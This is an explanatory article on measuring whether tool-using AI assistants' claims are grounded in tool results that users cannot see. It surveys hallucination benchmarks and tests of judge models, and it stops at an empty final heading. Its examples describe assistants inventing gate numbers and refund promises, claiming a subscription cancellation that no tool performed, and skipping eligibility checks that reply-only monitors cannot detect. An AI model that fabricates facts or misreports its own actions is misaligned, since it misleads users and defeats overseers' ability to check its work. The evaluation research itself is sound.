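# Measuring whether an AI assistant's claims are grounded when the user cannot see its tool results

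## Claims, tool results and who sees them

An AI assistant is a program that uses a language model to write replies to a user's messages. Many assistants can also use tools such as search engines, company databases and booking systems. The assistant sends the tool a request, receives data, and writes a reply that draws on it. The user usually sees only the reply.

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant when a flight leaves, and it replies 14:20. The assistant may have found that time in the airline's schedule, or it may have made up a plausible time after calling no tool or getting an error from one. The traveller reads the same sentence in every case. Finding out what happened requires comparing the reply with tool records that the traveller can't see.

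### What passes between user, model and tool

The operator, the company or developer that offers the assistant to the public, writes instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. These instructions set out how the assistant should behave and often contain facts about the business. After the user's message, the model writes either text for the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. A program runs the tool and adds the tool result, the text or data that comes back, to the conversation. The model then continues from everything so far, with another call or with the reply.

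Anthropic's developer guide *Handle tool calls* gives an example in which its model, Claude, calls a weather tool for San Francisco. The developer's code runs the lookup and sends back the text "15 degrees", or an error message with a flag if the lookup fails. Either result is sent in a message with the role "user", although no person wrote it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes a format in which tool results have their own role. Someone who sorted logs by role alone would therefore attribute the temperature to the user in Anthropic's format and to a tool in OpenAI's.

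A conversation's trace is its full record, including tool calls and tool results. The visible conversation consists of the user's messages and the assistant's replies. According to OpenAI, users typically see only the visible conversation and, "in some cases, messages to and from tools", and may not know that the operator's instructions exist. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, also tells the model to assume that the user may be unable to see what the operator wrote.

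| Part of the conversation | User | Model | Evaluator with the trace | Evaluator with the visible conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | Usually not | Yes | If the log includes them | No |
| User's messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model's hidden reasoning | At most a summary | Yes | Rarely in full | No |
| Tool calls | Usually not | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tool results | Usually not | Yes | Yes | No |
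| Replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Database behind the tool | No | Only through tool calls | In some benchmarks | No |

The model's column shows the most that the model can see. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long to process, the system drops some of it, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

Researchers build the same division into their tests. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline, with a language model playing a customer who cannot see the agent's exchanges with its tools. Neither the customer nor the agent can look into the database directly, but the scoring program can. It compares the final state of the database with the correct one and checks the replies for the information the customer needed. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) also hides tool calls and results from its simulated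 user, but gives both to the judge, a language model that rules on whether the agent met each request. The judge receives only the part of the dialogue that belongs to the request it is scoring. This is reasonable for scoring task success, but such a judge could not check a late remark about what the user said at the start.

*Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses two models to assess an agent's replies. A reader model gets only what the person who asked for the work has seen. A checker model gets the agent's whole working record and lists statements that the record contradicts or does not contain. Even an accurate reply can contain expressions that the reader model cannot interpret, such as a run name or a finding that appeared only in a tool result. Of 480 replies from eight models, 46% had at least one such expression.

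An evaluator needs the tool calls as well as the results. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) includes a short trace in which a user asks for a flight from London to Paris on May 20, but the assistant calls the search tool with Berlin as the destination. The tool returns flight BA8472 at 280 dollars, and the assistant reports it as a London to Paris flight at that price. The flight number and price match the tool result, so anyone who compares the reply with the result alone will miss the wrong destination in the call.

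### Grounded and factual

Evaluators usually start by splitting a reply into atomic claims, statements small enough to check one at a time. "Your flight leaves at 14:20 from gate B7" contains two. The evidence pool for a claim is everything it may legitimately rest on at that turn: the user's statements, the tool results so far and the operator's instructions. A claim is *grounded* if the evidence pool supports it, and *factual* if it is true. If the assistant names a gate in its first reply and a tool returns the same gate two turns later, the claim was still ungrounded when the user read it.

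The distinction is older than tool-using assistants. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separated faithfulness to a source from factuality about the world, and noted that some researchers used the source as the standard of fact, which makes the two indistinguishable. A claim can have one property without the other. If an airline moves a flight from 14:20 to 15:05 before updating its database, an assistant that reports the database's time makes a grounded but false claim. If the assistant makes up a gate that happens to be correct, the claim is factual but ungrounded.

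*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples about the Summer Olympics. In the first, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host after the Paris Games have taken place. The answer is out of date but agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. In the second, a document says the 2024 Games were held on Mars, and the user asks where they were held according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. The first verdict depends on treating training data as a source. The evidence pool excludes training data, so the Tokyo answer would count as ungrounded unless a tool or the user had supplied it.

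A reply's grounding can change while its wording stays the same. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) use this in *ToolHACE* to make test cases for hallucination detectors. They delete fields from the tool result behind a correct answer. The answer is still correct, but the tool result no longer supports some of its values.

A *hallucination* is a claim presented as fact that the evidence pool either contradicts or fails to support. Researchers disagree about whether to include unsupported claims. For tasks with a given context, *HALoGEN* (2025) counts any claim that the context does not entail as a hallucination, even if it is correct. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) counts an answer as a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference answer or itself, or gets a specific checkable detail wrong, so correct additions are allowed. This narrower rule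 makes sense for quiz-like questions, where the reference answer is short and a good reply may well add to it. It suits lookups badly, because an assistant that guesses gates would pass whenever it guessed right, and the traveller could not tell which guesses were right.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that such disputes come from unstated assumptions. In their account, a definition must specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world the model can see) and a policy for conflicts between sources. A truth function then marks each claim true, false or unknown. An output counts as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is marked false; unknown claims do not count. For a tool-using assistant, the evidence pool replaces the reference world, and an unknown claim also counts as a hallucination if the reply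 presents it as fact.

Counting only contradicted claims, rather than all unsupported ones, can change a score substantially. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) had three annotators label 888 claims from conversations based on retrieved documents. The annotators found 213 claims that lacked evidence and only 8 that the evidence contradicted, even though the researchers had added conversations with suspected contradictions. Counting contradictions alone would have missed about 96% of the unsupported or contradicted claims. The conversations came from older research datasets, not live tool lookups, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

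A *fabrication* is a hallucination that states a specific value or event found in no source, such as "Gate B7" when no source contains a gate number. An unsupported remark that the airline is relaxed about late changes is a hallucination but not a fabrication. A *misattribution* is a claim that one source supports but the assistant credits to another, as when it writes "as you told me" about a figure from a database.

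The assistant's earlier replies do not count as evidence. The hallucination evaluator from Arize, which publishes software for evaluating AI systems, treats user messages, tool results and retrieved documents as authoritative but does not accept earlier assistant turns as independent evidence. Lewis and colleagues are a little more permissive and let verified earlier claims support later ones. Under both approaches, repeating an invented gate does not count as evidence for it.

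### The airline example

In an invented case that combines these distinctions, a traveller writes to an airline's assistant, gives a flight number and a day, and mentions one checked bag. The assistant calls a flight-information tool with the right number and day. The tool returns a departure time of 14:20, a baggage allowance of 23 kg, and a null (empty) gate field. The assistant tells the traveller that the flight leaves at 14:20 from gate B7, that the baggage allowance is 23 kg, and that rebooking is free. In a later turn, it writes that the traveller mentioned two bags.

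| Claim | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The flight leaves at 14:20 | Tool result | Grounded |
| The allowance is 23 kg | Tool result | Grounded |
| The gate is B7 | Invention | Fabrication |
| Rebooking is free | Operator's instructions or invention | Open |
| The traveller mentioned two bags | Invention, against a user statement | Fabrication |

The time and the allowance are grounded even if the airline's database is out of date. The flight number, the day and the single bag are user statements, and the assistant could repeat any of them on the traveller's word.

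A null gate could mean that the airline has not assigned one or that the database does not record it. Neither meaning supports the answer "Gate B7". Ivanov and colleagues provoke this kind of error on purpose. In one of their examples, a tool should return the red, green and blue values of a colour. The researchers remove red and blue, but the answer still gives all three.

The remark about two bags is a different kind of error because no tool is involved. It is the only error in the example that the traveller can catch alone, by scrolling up. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, separates misremembered facts from earlier turns from misread tool results. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026), which uses a scoring rubric for tool-use records, also counts wrong references to a user's earlier constraints as hallucination. The remark is not a misattribution, since no source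 supports two bags. It would have been a misattribution if the assistant had written that the traveller mentioned a 23 kg allowance.

Claims can also come from inference or background knowledge. The claim that the flight leaves in the afternoon follows from 14:20, but the claim that two bags could weigh 23 kg each does not follow from the tool result, which doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each bag or to all of them together. Evaluators differ on which inferences they accept. Arize accepts what follows necessarily from the conversation, while *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, in its rule for the arguments of tool calls, accepts what is "reasonably derivable". A remark that airlines often assign gates on the day of travel would be background knowledge. No source in the conversation supplies it, but Arize accepts ordinary general knowledge that doesn't contradict the conversation.

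The example does not show where the assistant got the claim that rebooking is free, because it leaves out the operator's instructions. If they state that every ticket allows free changes, the claim is grounded, even though neither the traveller nor the tool mentioned it. If they limit free changes to certain fares, the claim is not grounded unless a tool result shows that the traveller bought one of those fares. If they do not cover rebooking, the assistant made the claim up. Real policies are at least this detailed. The airline policy that Yao and colleagues wrote for *τ-bench* varies the baggage allowance with membership status and cabin class, and in one of their cases the agent has to refuse a change to a basic economy flight and offer to cancel and rebook instead. Only the agent has the policy text, not the simulated customer. An evaluator who has every tool result but not the operator's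 instructions has to leave the rebooking claim unclassified.

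## How a grounding score is computed

An evaluator works through the conversation one reply at a time. The evaluator splits each reply into atomic claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, gathers the evidence pool as it stood at that turn, and decides whether the pool supports the claim. The evaluator then adds up the verdicts to get a score. Researchers broadly agree on these steps but differ on the details, which can change a score by a factor of several.

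### Origins

In the first hidden lookups of this kind, a person played the assistant. In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired people to chat about topics such as Gouda cheese and bowling. Before each reply, a search system showed one of them, the wizard, passages from Wikipedia. The wizard marked the one sentence the reply would use, or chose "no sentence used". The other person, the apprentice, saw only the messages, as an assistant's user usually does today. The resulting dataset contains 22,311 conversations and records which sentence, if any, the wizard used for each reply.

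The wizards often wrote replies that the sentence they had marked did not fully support. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, had annotators check 200 wizard replies. The marked sentence fully supported only 15.6% of the replies the annotators could rate, probably in large part because the instructions told wizards to be engaging and not to parrot the passages.

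The standard behind that figure is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A source P supports a statement s if an ordinary hearer would agree that "According to P, s". Annotators first read the reply without the source and said whether they could understand it. They saw the source only afterwards, because readers who can see it tend to overlook vagueness in the reply. If any part of the reply lacked support, the whole reply failed.

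*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar standard to 12,288 replies from four dialogue models to build the BEGIN benchmark. It added a "generic" label for replies such as "I don't know about that", so that admitting ignorance would not count as an error. About 70% of the replies contained something the source did not support. In a pilot, the researchers tried to separate unsupported, contradictory and off-topic replies, but found the boundaries too hard to define. *FaithDial* (2022) edited the hallucinated replies in *Wizard of Wikipedia* to agree with their sources, which produced training data for dialogue models and hallucination detectors.

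These projects judged whole replies. *FActScore* (2023) instead scored long texts fact by fact. For a text y and a knowledge source C:

f(y) = number of atomic facts in y that C supports ÷ number of atomic facts in y

A model's score is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it answers. This measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts or declining to answer more prompts. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the formula: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source contains no conflicting or overlapping information. All three are doubtful for an assistant with tools. For example, a wrong gate matters more to a traveller than a wrong remark about legroom, and two tools may return different departure times.

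### From reply to verdict

A sentence can contain claims it doesn't state outright. Lewis and colleagues instruct their splitting model to list what a sentence presupposes as well as what it asserts. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields one claim about embroidery and another about the speaker. The airline assistant could make its error about the bags in the same way, with a phrase like "with your two bags, allow extra time".

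It also helps to split the whole reply into claims at once. The original *FActScore* method first cuts a text into sentences, which can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. In tests with two models on two dialogue datasets, its accuracy was 4.4% to 11.7% lower with that step than without it.

The next step is to resolve references to earlier turns. Rashkin and colleagues give the example "he was 25 years old", which nobody can check by itself. It follows questions about George Harrison's first solo album, so the claim to check is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Failing to resolve a reference can reverse a verdict. In one *FaithDial* conversation about the Chainsmokers, a reply credits "the EDM-pop duo" with a breakthrough song in 2014. The original annotation marks the reply as unverifiable, probably because the phrase is ambiguous without the earlier turns.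 With those turns restored, the document supports every claim in the reply.

The evidence pool includes only what came before the reply being scored, and each item in it needs a label. Arize asks for a readable transcript that gives the role for every turn and marks tool outputs. It warns that without these labels, its evaluator cannot distinguish a tool result from an unverified remark by the assistant.

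Tool calls also need checking. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* uses a judge to check every call in its synthetic conversations and discards those in which the assistant made up an argument value.

The verdict on each claim can come from human annotators, a judge or an entailment model.

### VISTA

Lewis and colleagues published VISTA at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026. It uses three prompts to score conversations based on retrieved documents. The first splits the reply into claims, using the earlier conversation as context. The second compares each claim with the retrieved document and a store of claims from earlier turns, and marks it as verified or unverifiable. The third sorts the unverifiable claims into four kinds. The counts in the table come from the human study of 888 claims.

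| Label | Meaning | Example | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The document or the store supports it | Big Science Park is an outdoor laboratory | 418 |
| Lacking evidence | Factual, but the evidence does not settle it | The Cleveland Guardians are Ohio's only baseball team | 213 |
| Contradicted | The evidence says otherwise | Big Science Park is an indoor laboratory | 8 |
| Out-of-scope | Opinion, personal experience or conversational remark | The speaker's favourite painter is Monet | 227 |
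| Abstention | Refusal or admission of ignorance | The speaker does not know how many dog breeds there are | 22 |

After each reply, the verified and out-of-scope claims enter the store. The store can also start with background facts about the assistant, which could naturally include an operator's instructions. The benchmarks supplied no such facts, so Lewis and colleagues started with an empty store and did not test this feature.

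The comparison covered VISTA, *FActScore* and a plain judge, which is a single prompt that asks whether a reply is faithful to the document. Eight models ran each method: GPT-4o, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of Llama, two sizes of Qwen, and Mistral-7B. The task was to say whether a reply contained anything unverifiable. The four datasets were AIS, BEGIN, *FaithDial* and FADE. Replies in FADE are based on a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the eight models.

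| Dataset | Replies | VISTA | *FActScore* | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 500 | 59–64% | 52–59% | 46–57% |
| BEGIN | 500 | 72–87% | 53–71% | 47–79% |
| FaithDial | 2,229 | 65–82% | 48–67% | 36–73% |
| FADE | 639 | 62–66% | 46–60% | 42–62% |

VISTA beat *FActScore* in all 32 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.8 to 24.8 percentage points, although some of the small leads on AIS were not statistically significant. It beat the plain judge in 30 of them. The plain judge did better with the larger Llama model on BEGIN and FaithDial, by a point or two at most. Smaller open models gained the most from VISTA. Even so, accuracy on AIS was only about 60%, which is poor for a yes-or-no question.

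Some of the fault lies with the datasets' labels. In the human study, three linguistics students annotated 227 replies from 140 conversations. DeepSeek first split the replies into claims, which the students could add to, edit or delete before labelling. The students agreed closely with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement) but disagreed with the original labels on 60 replies. The datasets had passed 52 of these, but the students found something unverifiable in each. Of the 52, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted facts, and 18 contained opinions or expressions of uncertainty. The students' instructions and seeing the claims listed one by one may have made them stricter.

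VISTA with GPT-5 or DeepSeek agreed with the students' labels on about 92.5% of replies. But a program that always answered "unverifiable" would score 83%, because the students found at least one unverifiable claim in 189 of the 227 replies. VISTA with the larger Llama model scored only 80%. The results for single claims are more informative. GPT-5 chose the correct one of the five labels for 82% of claims, but it marked as verified 41 of the 213 claims that lacked evidence. The smaller Llama model marked 109 of those 213 as verified.

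Lewis and colleagues also tested VISTA with parts removed, using DeepSeek on FaithDial. Without the earlier conversation in the splitting step, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.2%. Without the worked examples in the prompts, it fell to 70.2%. Removing the store of earlier claims made no difference, since the retrieved document was usually enough to judge a claim.

Including the earlier conversation mattered far more for detecting contradictions between turns. VISTA's second and third prompts leave it out by default, so the model may mistake a claim that the assistant's brother lives out of town and a claim that the brother lives in the city for claims about two brothers. On 500 conversations, half of which contained a contradiction, GPT-5's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, with 100 as the best) was 24.9 with the default prompts and 86.1 with the full conversation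 added. A plain judge using GPT-5 scored slightly higher, at 89.1.

In a separate test, VISTA recognised 231 of 250 abstentions and raised 28 false alarms on 250 ordinary answers. In seven of the 19 misses, the splitting step had dropped the refusal, which left no claim to label.

### Counting replies in tool-using conversations

None of VISTA's main datasets contains tool calls. *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures grounding in emotional-support conversations where the assistant can call 31 tools for things like maps, weather and news. A language model plays the user and cannot see the tool results. After each reply, a judge that can see them decides whether the reply contains factual content about the situation, such as a named café or the weather. It then decides whether any of that content came from neither the user nor a tool.

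For a conversation with T replies, of which F contain factual content and H contain hallucinated content, the three measures are:

- factual content ratio = F ÷ T
- hallucination ratio = H ÷ T
- hallucination rate = H ÷ F, if F is greater than zero

Sui and colleagues average each measure over conversations, so long and short conversations count equally. The third average excludes conversations without any factual reply.

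A model can score well on the second measure by saying little. With tools, Qwen3-8B hallucinated in 5% of its replies and Qwen-plus in 30%. But only 52% of Qwen3-8B's replies offered factual content, compared with 83% of Qwen-plus's. The third measure corrects for this, and the gap is still wide, with Qwen3-8B at 7% and Qwen-plus at 35%. Access to tools lowered the hallucination rate of all nine models tested. Gemini-2.5-flash's rate fell from 65% to 21%.

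The score is computed per reply, so a reply with one invented café counts the same as a reply with five. The judge identifies only the most important hallucination in each reply, so its output can't be used to calculate a rate per claim. In a human check of 150 replies, annotators agreed with 89% of the judge's hallucination flags, and its F1 score of 82 implies that it missed about a quarter of the hallucinations they found. The true rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than the reported ones. When the judge flags a detail, the simulated user's next message expresses doubt about it. Few real users would get such a hint, and the rest of the conversation may go differently without it.

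### Hard cases

Evaluators have to decide in advance what may count as evidence and which statements need any. Three current procedures make different choices.

| | Lewis and colleagues | Sui and colleagues | Arize |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's statements | Used to interpret the reply, not as evidence by default | Evidence | Evidence |
| Assistant's earlier replies | Verified and out-of-scope claims count | Not evidence | Not independent evidence |
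| General knowledge | Not accepted | Accepted if it adds no new place, event or other entity | Accepted if it contradicts nothing |
| Opinions and sympathy | Separate label | Ignored | Only facts about the situation need support |

Sums and other inferences depend on every premise. Rashkin and colleagues give an example in which a source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for the three *Lord of the Rings* films. To conclude that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes, a reader must add the times, know that these films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions. An evaluator should look for each premise in the evidence pool and then redo the arithmetic. If the airline assistant adds a bag fee from a tool to a fare it made up, the total is a fabrication even if the addition is correct.

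A claim that something doesn't exist needs evidence about everything it rules out. An empty search result supports "there is no earlier flight" only if the assistant searched the right route and day and the tool lists every flight. Otherwise it supports only the weaker claim that the search found none. "I couldn't find a gate" is harder to classify. VISTA would probably label it an abstention, but the assistant is also reporting a search. The trace contradicts that report if the assistant never looked or if the tool did return a gate.

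VISTA groups personal experience with taste as opinion, which suits a human wizard who says "I'm an engineer". When a tool-using assistant makes a similar statement, such as "I checked the schedule twice", the tool calls show whether it is true, so it should count as a factual claim.

The score also depends on how real opinions are counted. Of the 888 claims the students labelled, 470 (53%) were not verified. If opinions and abstentions don't count as errors, the error rate drops to 221 of 888 (25%). If they are also excluded from the denominator, it is 221 of 639 (35%).

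There is no clear line between common knowledge and claims that need a source. Sui and colleagues let an assistant call a park quiet once a map tool has returned it, although that park may be noisy. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to assume nothing beyond the text. For lookups, a workable rule is to accept general remarks without a source, such as "gates close before departure", but to require one for details of the user's own case, such as "your gate closes at 14:00".

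VISTA keeps claims judged unsupported out of its store so that an assistant's earlier errors do not count as evidence when it repeats them, but a wrong verdict can still let an unsupported claim in. GPT-5 wrongly verified 41 unsupported claims, and in a longer conversation each could have served as evidence later. Out-of-scope claims also enter the store, without any support.

Statements about what the user said need the user's messages as evidence. VISTA's default prompts omit those messages at the verdict stage, so its judge would not have the message in which the traveller mentioned one bag. It might mark "you mentioned two bags" as lacking evidence rather than contradicted, and it could also fail the correct statement "you mentioned one bag". An evaluator of tool-using assistants should therefore add the user's messages to the second and third prompts.

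### Scoring the airline conversation

Suppose the airline conversation has four replies and the operator's instructions allow free rebooking on every ticket. The first reply contains the claims about the departure time, the gate, the allowance and rebooking. The second repeats the departure time and the day of the flight. The third says that the traveller mentioned two bags, and the fourth only wishes the traveller a good trip.

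Two of the seven claims are then hallucinations, the one about the gate and the one about the two bags, so the rate is 29% by claim. Two of the four replies contain a hallucination, so the rate is 50% by reply. The rate by conversation is 100%, since the only conversation contains at least one hallucination. The grounding score can also be averaged by reply, much as *FActScore* averages by text. The first three replies are 75%, 100% and 0% grounded, and the fourth has no claims to score, so the average is 58%, although 71% of all the claims are grounded.

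If the evaluator doesn't have the operator's instructions, they can't tell whether the rebooking claim is supported. Counting it as unsupported raises the rate by claim to 43%, and leaving it out gives 33%. The other two rates stay the same, because the first reply already contains the invented gate.

If we add a second conversation with ten replies, each containing two grounded claims, the evaluator can pool the two conversations or, like Sui and colleagues, calculate a rate for each and average the two rates.

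| Share with a hallucination | First conversation | Second conversation | Pooled | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2 of 7 | 0 of 20 | 7% | 14% |
| Replies | 2 of 4 | 0 of 10 | 14% | 25% |
| Replies with factual content | 2 of 3 | 0 of 10 | 15% | 33% |
| Conversations | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 50% | 50% |

The same two errors produce rates from 7% to 50%, depending on the method. Pooling gives the long, error-free conversation more weight, while averaging gives it the same weight as the short, faulty one. The rate by claim best estimates how often a single statement is wrong, and the rate by conversation best estimates how many users receive at least one wrong statement.

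The rate by conversation also rises with length. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of containing a hallucination, 23% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one, and 64% of twenty-reply conversations would. The real increase is probably smaller, because assistants repeat their errors and the chances are therefore not independent. Comparing assistants by this rate still requires conversations of similar length.

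## What a judge can tell without seeing the tool results

In the airline conversation, the assistant invented gate B7 after the tool returned an empty gate field. Suppose the traveller and the assistant exchange the same messages in a second conversation, but this time the tool returns "B7". The claim is now grounded, but a judge that reads only the visible conversation gets the same input both times, so it cannot tell the grounded claim from the fabricated one.

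### The identical-view argument

The argument assumes only that the judge's verdict depends entirely on the text it receives. A judge that always gives the same answer to the same input will flag both gates or neither. If its answers vary from run to run, it will flag each with the same probability. A larger model, a better prompt or a vote among several judges may change how often the gate is flagged, but by the same amount in both conversations.

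Suppose an assistant retrieved 90 of the claims in a sample of 100 and invented the other 10, and the invented claims read just like the retrieved ones. A judge that flags 30% of claims will, on average, flag 30% of each group.

| | Retrieved claims | Invented claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | 3 |
| Passed | 63 | 7 |

Only 3 of the 30 flags (10%) are correct. Invented claims make up the same share of the whole sample, so an evaluator could do as well by picking 30 claims at random. A judge that flagged 60% of the claims would catch 6 inventions, but it would also flag 54 retrieved claims, and still only 10% of its flags would be correct. A judge that flagged nothing would be right about 90 of the 100 claims but would catch no inventions.

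The flag rate is also useless for estimating how often the assistant hallucinates. It is 30% here, while the true rate is 10%, and it would stay at 30% if the number of hallucinations halved or rose to 50.

The argument applies to pairs of conversations that look the same, so a judge's guesses can still beat chance across many different conversations. Suppose that 20 of the 100 claims name a gate, and that the assistant invented 8 of those but only 2 of the other 80 claims. A judge that flags every gate will catch 8 of the 10 inventions and raise 12 false flags, so 40% of its flags will be correct. Wording can help in the same way if an assistant phrases its guesses differently from its findings. But the judge still can't tell an invented gate from a retrieved one, and its guesses will get worse if the airline's database starts to return more gates.

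### What the visible conversation is enough for

A judge can catch some errors from the conversation alone. The traveller mentioned one bag, so the judge can tell that "you mentioned two bags" is wrong. If the assistant gives the departure time as 14:20 in one reply and 15:05 in another, the judge can tell that at least one is wrong, unless the airline changed the schedule in between, but it can't tell which time came from the tool.

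A judge can also use general knowledge to reject some claims without seeing a tool result, such as a claim that Heathrow is in Paris. But this tests whether a claim is factual, not whether it is grounded. General knowledge doesn't help with airport gates, order statuses or account balances, and looking these up is a typical reason for giving an assistant tools.

The argument does not apply to a judge with its own tools, because its verdict does not depend only on the conversation. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts passive judges, which cannot obtain missing evidence before they decide, with active ones that look for it. An active judge with access to the flight tool could repeat the assistant's lookup and find the gate field empty.

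However, a repeated lookup returns current data. If the assistant makes up gate B7 and the airline assigns that gate an hour later, the judge will find support for the made-up answer. Evidence should therefore count only if it was available to the assistant when it replied. This also rules out records the assistant had no permission to open, such as a crew-only notice. The same rule applies to claims about what other people knew. A claim that check-in staff knew about a delay at noon should be judged by what they could read at noon, not by a report filed that evening. Availability isn't enough, though, because a gate listed in the database doesn't ground a reply if the assistant never looked it up.

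*EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark of 220 tasks for agents that operate websites, shows its judge only the screenshots that the system captured during the agent's run. The judge does not visit the live sites, so later changes to a page cannot affect the verdict.

### A refund desk with known faults

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested the identical-view argument on a simulated customer-support desk where the correct verdict on every trace is certain. A script plays the assistant, which has seven tools and works through six steps: it identifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues a refund or escalates the case, and replies. The cases fall into six scenarios, including full refunds, refunds minus a restocking fee, expired deadlines and orders that belong to someone else. The refund tool is designed to refund an order even if nobody has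 checked its eligibility, as a real payment system would.

To create a fault, a program changes one step of a correct run and replays the run, so that the tools themselves produce every result. The set contains 400 traces, made up of 100 correct runs and 50 runs with each of six faults. Each faulty run has a clean original, the correct run that the program altered. This makes it possible to calculate a judge's paired discrimination:

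paired discrimination = share of faulty runs that the judge flags − share of their clean originals that it flags

A score of 1 means the judge flags every faulty run and none of the originals. A score of 0 means it flags both equally often, like the judge that flagged 30% of retrieved claims and 30% of invented ones. The main comparison uses 251 pairs, because the judges had not seen the clean originals of the other 49 faults.

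The reply-only judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model from 2024. It received the customer's request, the final reply, and an instruction not to count the unseen steps as evidence of a failure. The step-checking judge was the same model, but it received the full trace and an instruction to check each step against the desk's written procedure.

| Fault | Reply changes | Reply-only judge: flagged | Reply-only judge: discrimination | Step-checking judge: flagged | Step-checking judge: discrimination |
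|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
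| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The reply-only judge flagged 33% of the clean runs. As expected, it could not distinguish faulty runs from the originals for the four faults that leave the reply unchanged. In all 151 of those pairs, it gave both runs the same verdict, confidence and explanation.

The judge's 76% for wrong refunds reflects its tendency to flag replies that announced a refund, rather than skill at spotting wrong ones. It flagged 10 of 17 correct refunds with a restocking fee and 13 of 17 correct full refunds, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the script escalated because the deadline had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The program inserted wrong refunds only into cases with a restocking fee, which the judge tended to flag even when the refund was correct. Llama 3.1 8B, as a step-checking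 judge, flagged almost every run (397 of 400), so its detection rate was 99% but its discrimination was about zero.

When Qwen2.5 could see the trace, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. But 100 clean runs are too few to rule out a false-flag rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of its flags would be correct. With the same share of faulty runs, 9% of the reply-only judge's flags would be correct.

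Of the six faults, the invented promises are the closest to a hallucination in a reply. The program added one of four sentences to an otherwise correct reply, such as a promise that a courier would collect the item the next morning. The step-checking judge caught only 9 of the 50 cases, although the procedure in the judge's prompt told the assistant to assert only what the tool results support. It caught all eight cases that promised a 10-euro voucher as an apology, but only one of the 42 that used the other three sentences.

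In one of the misses, the assistant claimed in its reply to have cancelled a subscription linked to the order, though no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge checked all six steps, found that each followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it. A judge needs the trace to tell retrieved content from invented content that reads the same, but even with the trace it may not compare the reply with the tool results.

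The two judges differed in their instructions as well as in what they could see. In October 2026, Mohammadi tested all four combinations on the 400 runs and the 41 clean originals that had been missing.

| Judge sees | Task | Clean runs flagged | Discrimination, reply unchanged | Discrimination, invented promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.18 |
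| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.18 |

When the judge could not see the steps, neither task helped it catch faults that left the reply unchanged. When it could see them, asking it to focus on the reply made it miss some procedural faults and barely helped it catch invented promises. In August, a majority vote among three answers from the step-checking judge caught 16% of the invented promises, no better than a single answer. Mohammadi did not test a judge that checks the reply claim by claim, as VISTA does, and such a judge might do better.

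Detection rates can also be unstable. The October run used the same model and prompt as the earlier run, and only the software that ran the model was newer. Yet on the four faults that left the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge's detection rates fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while discrimination stayed at zero.

The zero holds for any judge that receives the same input for both runs, however capable it is. A stronger model may well catch more than 18%, since that figure comes from only one small model, one prompt and four sentences.

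Artificial faults may also differ from real ones. When Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 run the desk for 60 cases, a rule-based program found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. Stopping early tends to show in the reply, and the reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, while the step-checking judge flagged 6. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the program had passed, while the step-checking judge flagged 4. Because the program does not read replies, these cases give no estimate of how often the model invents promises on its own.

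### Judges that have the trace

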